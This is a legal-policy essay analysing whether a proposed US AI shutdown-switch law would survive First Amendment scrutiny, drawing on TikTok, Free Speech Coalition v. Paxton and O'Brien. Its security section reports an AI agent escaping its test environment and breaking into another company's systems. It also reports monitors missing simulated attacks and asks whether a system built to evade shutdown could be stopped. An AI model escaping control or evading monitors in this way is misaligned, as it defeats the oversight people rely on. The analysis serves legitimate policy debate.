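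The decision has limits as a precedent for AI. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, and an American developer is not under a foreign adversary's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. That could matter for emergency orders under the federal bill, because the Secretary must first consult the Director of National Intelligence and might rely on such evidence. The Court did not analyse the law as a prior restraint, even though the government did not dispute that it would effectively ban the app. A future government could cite that omission, but it is not a ruling on the question.

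Five months later, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of that material, and an age check deters some of them. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, called this burden incidental. He reasoned that Texas's power to keep such material from children includes "the ordinary and appropriate means" of enforcing it. He compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards in *O'Brien* and applied intermediate scrutiny.

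A government could adapt this argument to a shutdown switch by reasoning that if it may stop a model that is attacking a power grid, it may also require the equipment needed to stop it. The argument works only if the power to stop the model is itself constitutional, so it is stronger for a switch intended for a model that has escaped control than for one intended for a model that gives forbidden answers.

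Thomas also distinguished between banning speech and merely burdening it, but he added in a footnote that the distinction does not change the level of scrutiny when the speech is fully protected. Most of what a chatbot writes, such as recipes or legal research, would be fully protected if it is speech at all. So even though a capability duty leaves the model running, the government would do better to argue that the duty is content-neutral than that it only burdens speech.

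Kagan wrote for the three dissenters that the Texas law was nothing like an incidental restraint, which in her view regulates conduct and only occasionally affects expression. She said Texas had acted directly on speech, because its law applied to a website based on how much sexual material the site contained. A duty based on computing cost fits her description of an incidental restraint better than the Texas law did, but it would affect expression more than occasionally if nearly every covered system were a chatbot.

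Lower courts still disagree about how strictly to review rules aimed at conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes two federal appeals court rulings from the same day in August 2025. Both courts considered the burden on speech incidental, but the Eighth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on referring children for gender transition procedures, while the Sixth Circuit applied only rational basis review in upholding a licensing law for online auctioneers. A developer's chances against a shutdown requirement could therefore depend partly on where it sued.

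### A fine for a missing switch

An example shows how much the level of review matters. Suppose Congress passes the federal bill, and a company refuses to build a shutdown switch for its hosted chatbot. The company spent $150 million on computing to develop the chatbot, which earned $800 million last year. After a hearing, the Secretary fines the company the maximum of $2 million a day for 30 days, or $60 million. No incident has occurred, nobody has ordered the model offline, and the chatbot answers questions throughout. The company asks a court to cancel the fine.

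If the court follows Arcara, the company loses quickly, because the government fined it for lacking a piece of equipment, and lacking equipment expresses nothing. To get First Amendment review, the company would have to show that the law inevitably singles out expression, and the government would answer that the bill sets its thresholds by cost and revenue. Without that review, Congress needs only a rational reason, and being able to stop a dangerous machine is clearly one.

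If the court applies the O'Brien test, the company would probably concede that Congress can regulate a nationwide commercial service. The company would struggle to show that the government's interest is connected to expression, since the duty applies regardless of what the chatbot says. The parties would mostly dispute whether the switch makes people safer and how much speech it burdens.

### Need, burden and security

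The government would begin its argument with an incident from July 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that the sponsors cited the incident when they introduced the bill. In the TikTok case, the Court allowed Congress to act on a reasonable prediction about what China might do. The government has stronger evidence here because a developer actually lost control of its system.

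CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the bill would not cover the event that inspired it. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing the agent. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's computers has left that environment. The exemption limits only what counts as an incident, and therefore when the Secretary can issue an emergency order. The capability duty has no such exemption. A company that qualifies because of a product already on the market must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include expensive models it has not yet released.

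A shutdown switch could have helped only if someone had known to use it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plenty of time to use a switch. The bill requires companies to report incidents they know about, but it does not require monitoring that would detect them. Detection is still unreliable. In Anthropic's own tests, its monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten attempts at each. The most capable systems also run across many computers, so there is no single machine to turn off, and researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

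The company could use all of this to argue that the switch gives a false sense of safety. That argument would probably fail under intermediate scrutiny, because a switch that works in some emergencies serves the government's interest better than no switch. The company would have a better case if it could show that capable models routinely defeat such switches.

The burden on companies also matters. According to Axios, when OpenAI's monitoring flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule applies to agents that OpenAI is monitoring, so it does not prove that the company could stop its whole public service that fast. But a company that sets itself such a deadline presumably has the means to meet it. The bill also covers only companies with very large revenues. The software company MuleSoft already sells a smaller control,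 an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account.

Texas benefited in *Free Speech Coalition* because its law required age-checking methods that pornographic websites and other industries already used. The government could make the same point about shutdown switches. It could also argue that the O'Brien test concerns the burden on speech, and that spending money on a switch does not change any of the model's answers. The company would have to connect the cost to expression, perhaps by showing that it had to limit its service to pay for the work, which would be hard for a company with $800 million in revenue.

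The company might reply that a law is unnecessary if developers are already building switches. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's buffer zones around abortion clinics, partly because the state had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. The federal bill is open to a similar criticism because it gives the Secretary 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards but only 90 to issue the mandatory rule, which would be due before anyone could find out whether the voluntary standards were enough. The government's best answer is that OpenAI overhauled its response system only after the Hugging Face incident. A company under commercial pressure could also neglect a voluntary system, and the public would learn about it only in an emergency.

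The most serious practical objection, raised in the CyberScoop article, is that a mandatory kill switch is a back door, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. As banks and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt them all at once.

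This danger is real, but the comparison overstates it. The company would keep control of the switch and would not have to give the government a key, and anyone who runs a hosted model already has some way to turn it off. The bill might make shutdown faster and more centralised, which would also help an intruder. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule, and could reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown or by allowing companies to move essential customers to a backup.

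A court would probably leave that choice to Congress and the Secretary. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court refused to reject a content-neutral policy that rested on reasonable findings and substantial evidence, even if another policy might be better. The security objection would matter legally only if the company could prove that the switch made its systems more dangerous overall, because the law would then fail to serve its purpose. On the evidence available in December 2026, the company would probably have to pay the fine.

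### The two stricter outcomes

Strict scrutiny would not apply on the present facts, but it would if the Secretary used a yearly update to limit the duty to chatbots that discuss elections or medicine. The rule would then depend on content, because the company could escape the duty by making its chatbot avoid those subjects. Strict scrutiny would also apply if the company could prove that officials had designed the rule to punish a model for its political answers.

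Under strict scrutiny, the company would probably avoid the fine. Evidence that helped the government under *O'Brien* would help the company here. If leading developers already keep shutdown switches voluntarily, published standards might work as well as a legal duty while restricting less speech. The government would also have to explain why being able to slow a model down or disable one feature was not enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court described *Humanitarian Law Project* as the only First Amendment case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it. The government could ask for the same deference on national security, but it would struggle to explain why the danger came only from models that discuss elections or medicine.

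To win on prior restraint, the company would have to show that the government had forbidden its speech. It could argue that nobody can afford $2 million a day for long, so the law in effect bars developers from running a model until it has a switch. But most safety rules have the same effect, including fire codes for theatres. The fine also does not fit Alexander's definition, because it penalizes missing equipment and does not order anyone to stop communicating. If a court accepted the company's argument, it would almost certainly strike down the fine, because the government would have to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints and could not point to any incident involving this model.

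The prior-restraint argument could be much stronger against a different kind of switch. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. A model on these chips would stop unless someone renewed its permission, whereas a model with an ordinary switch keeps running until someone stops it. If a government agency issued the permissions, an official could stop a model by doing nothing, much as Maryland's film board could once keep a film off the screen by not approving it. The federal bill does not require such chips, but it leaves the technical details to the Secretary's rule.
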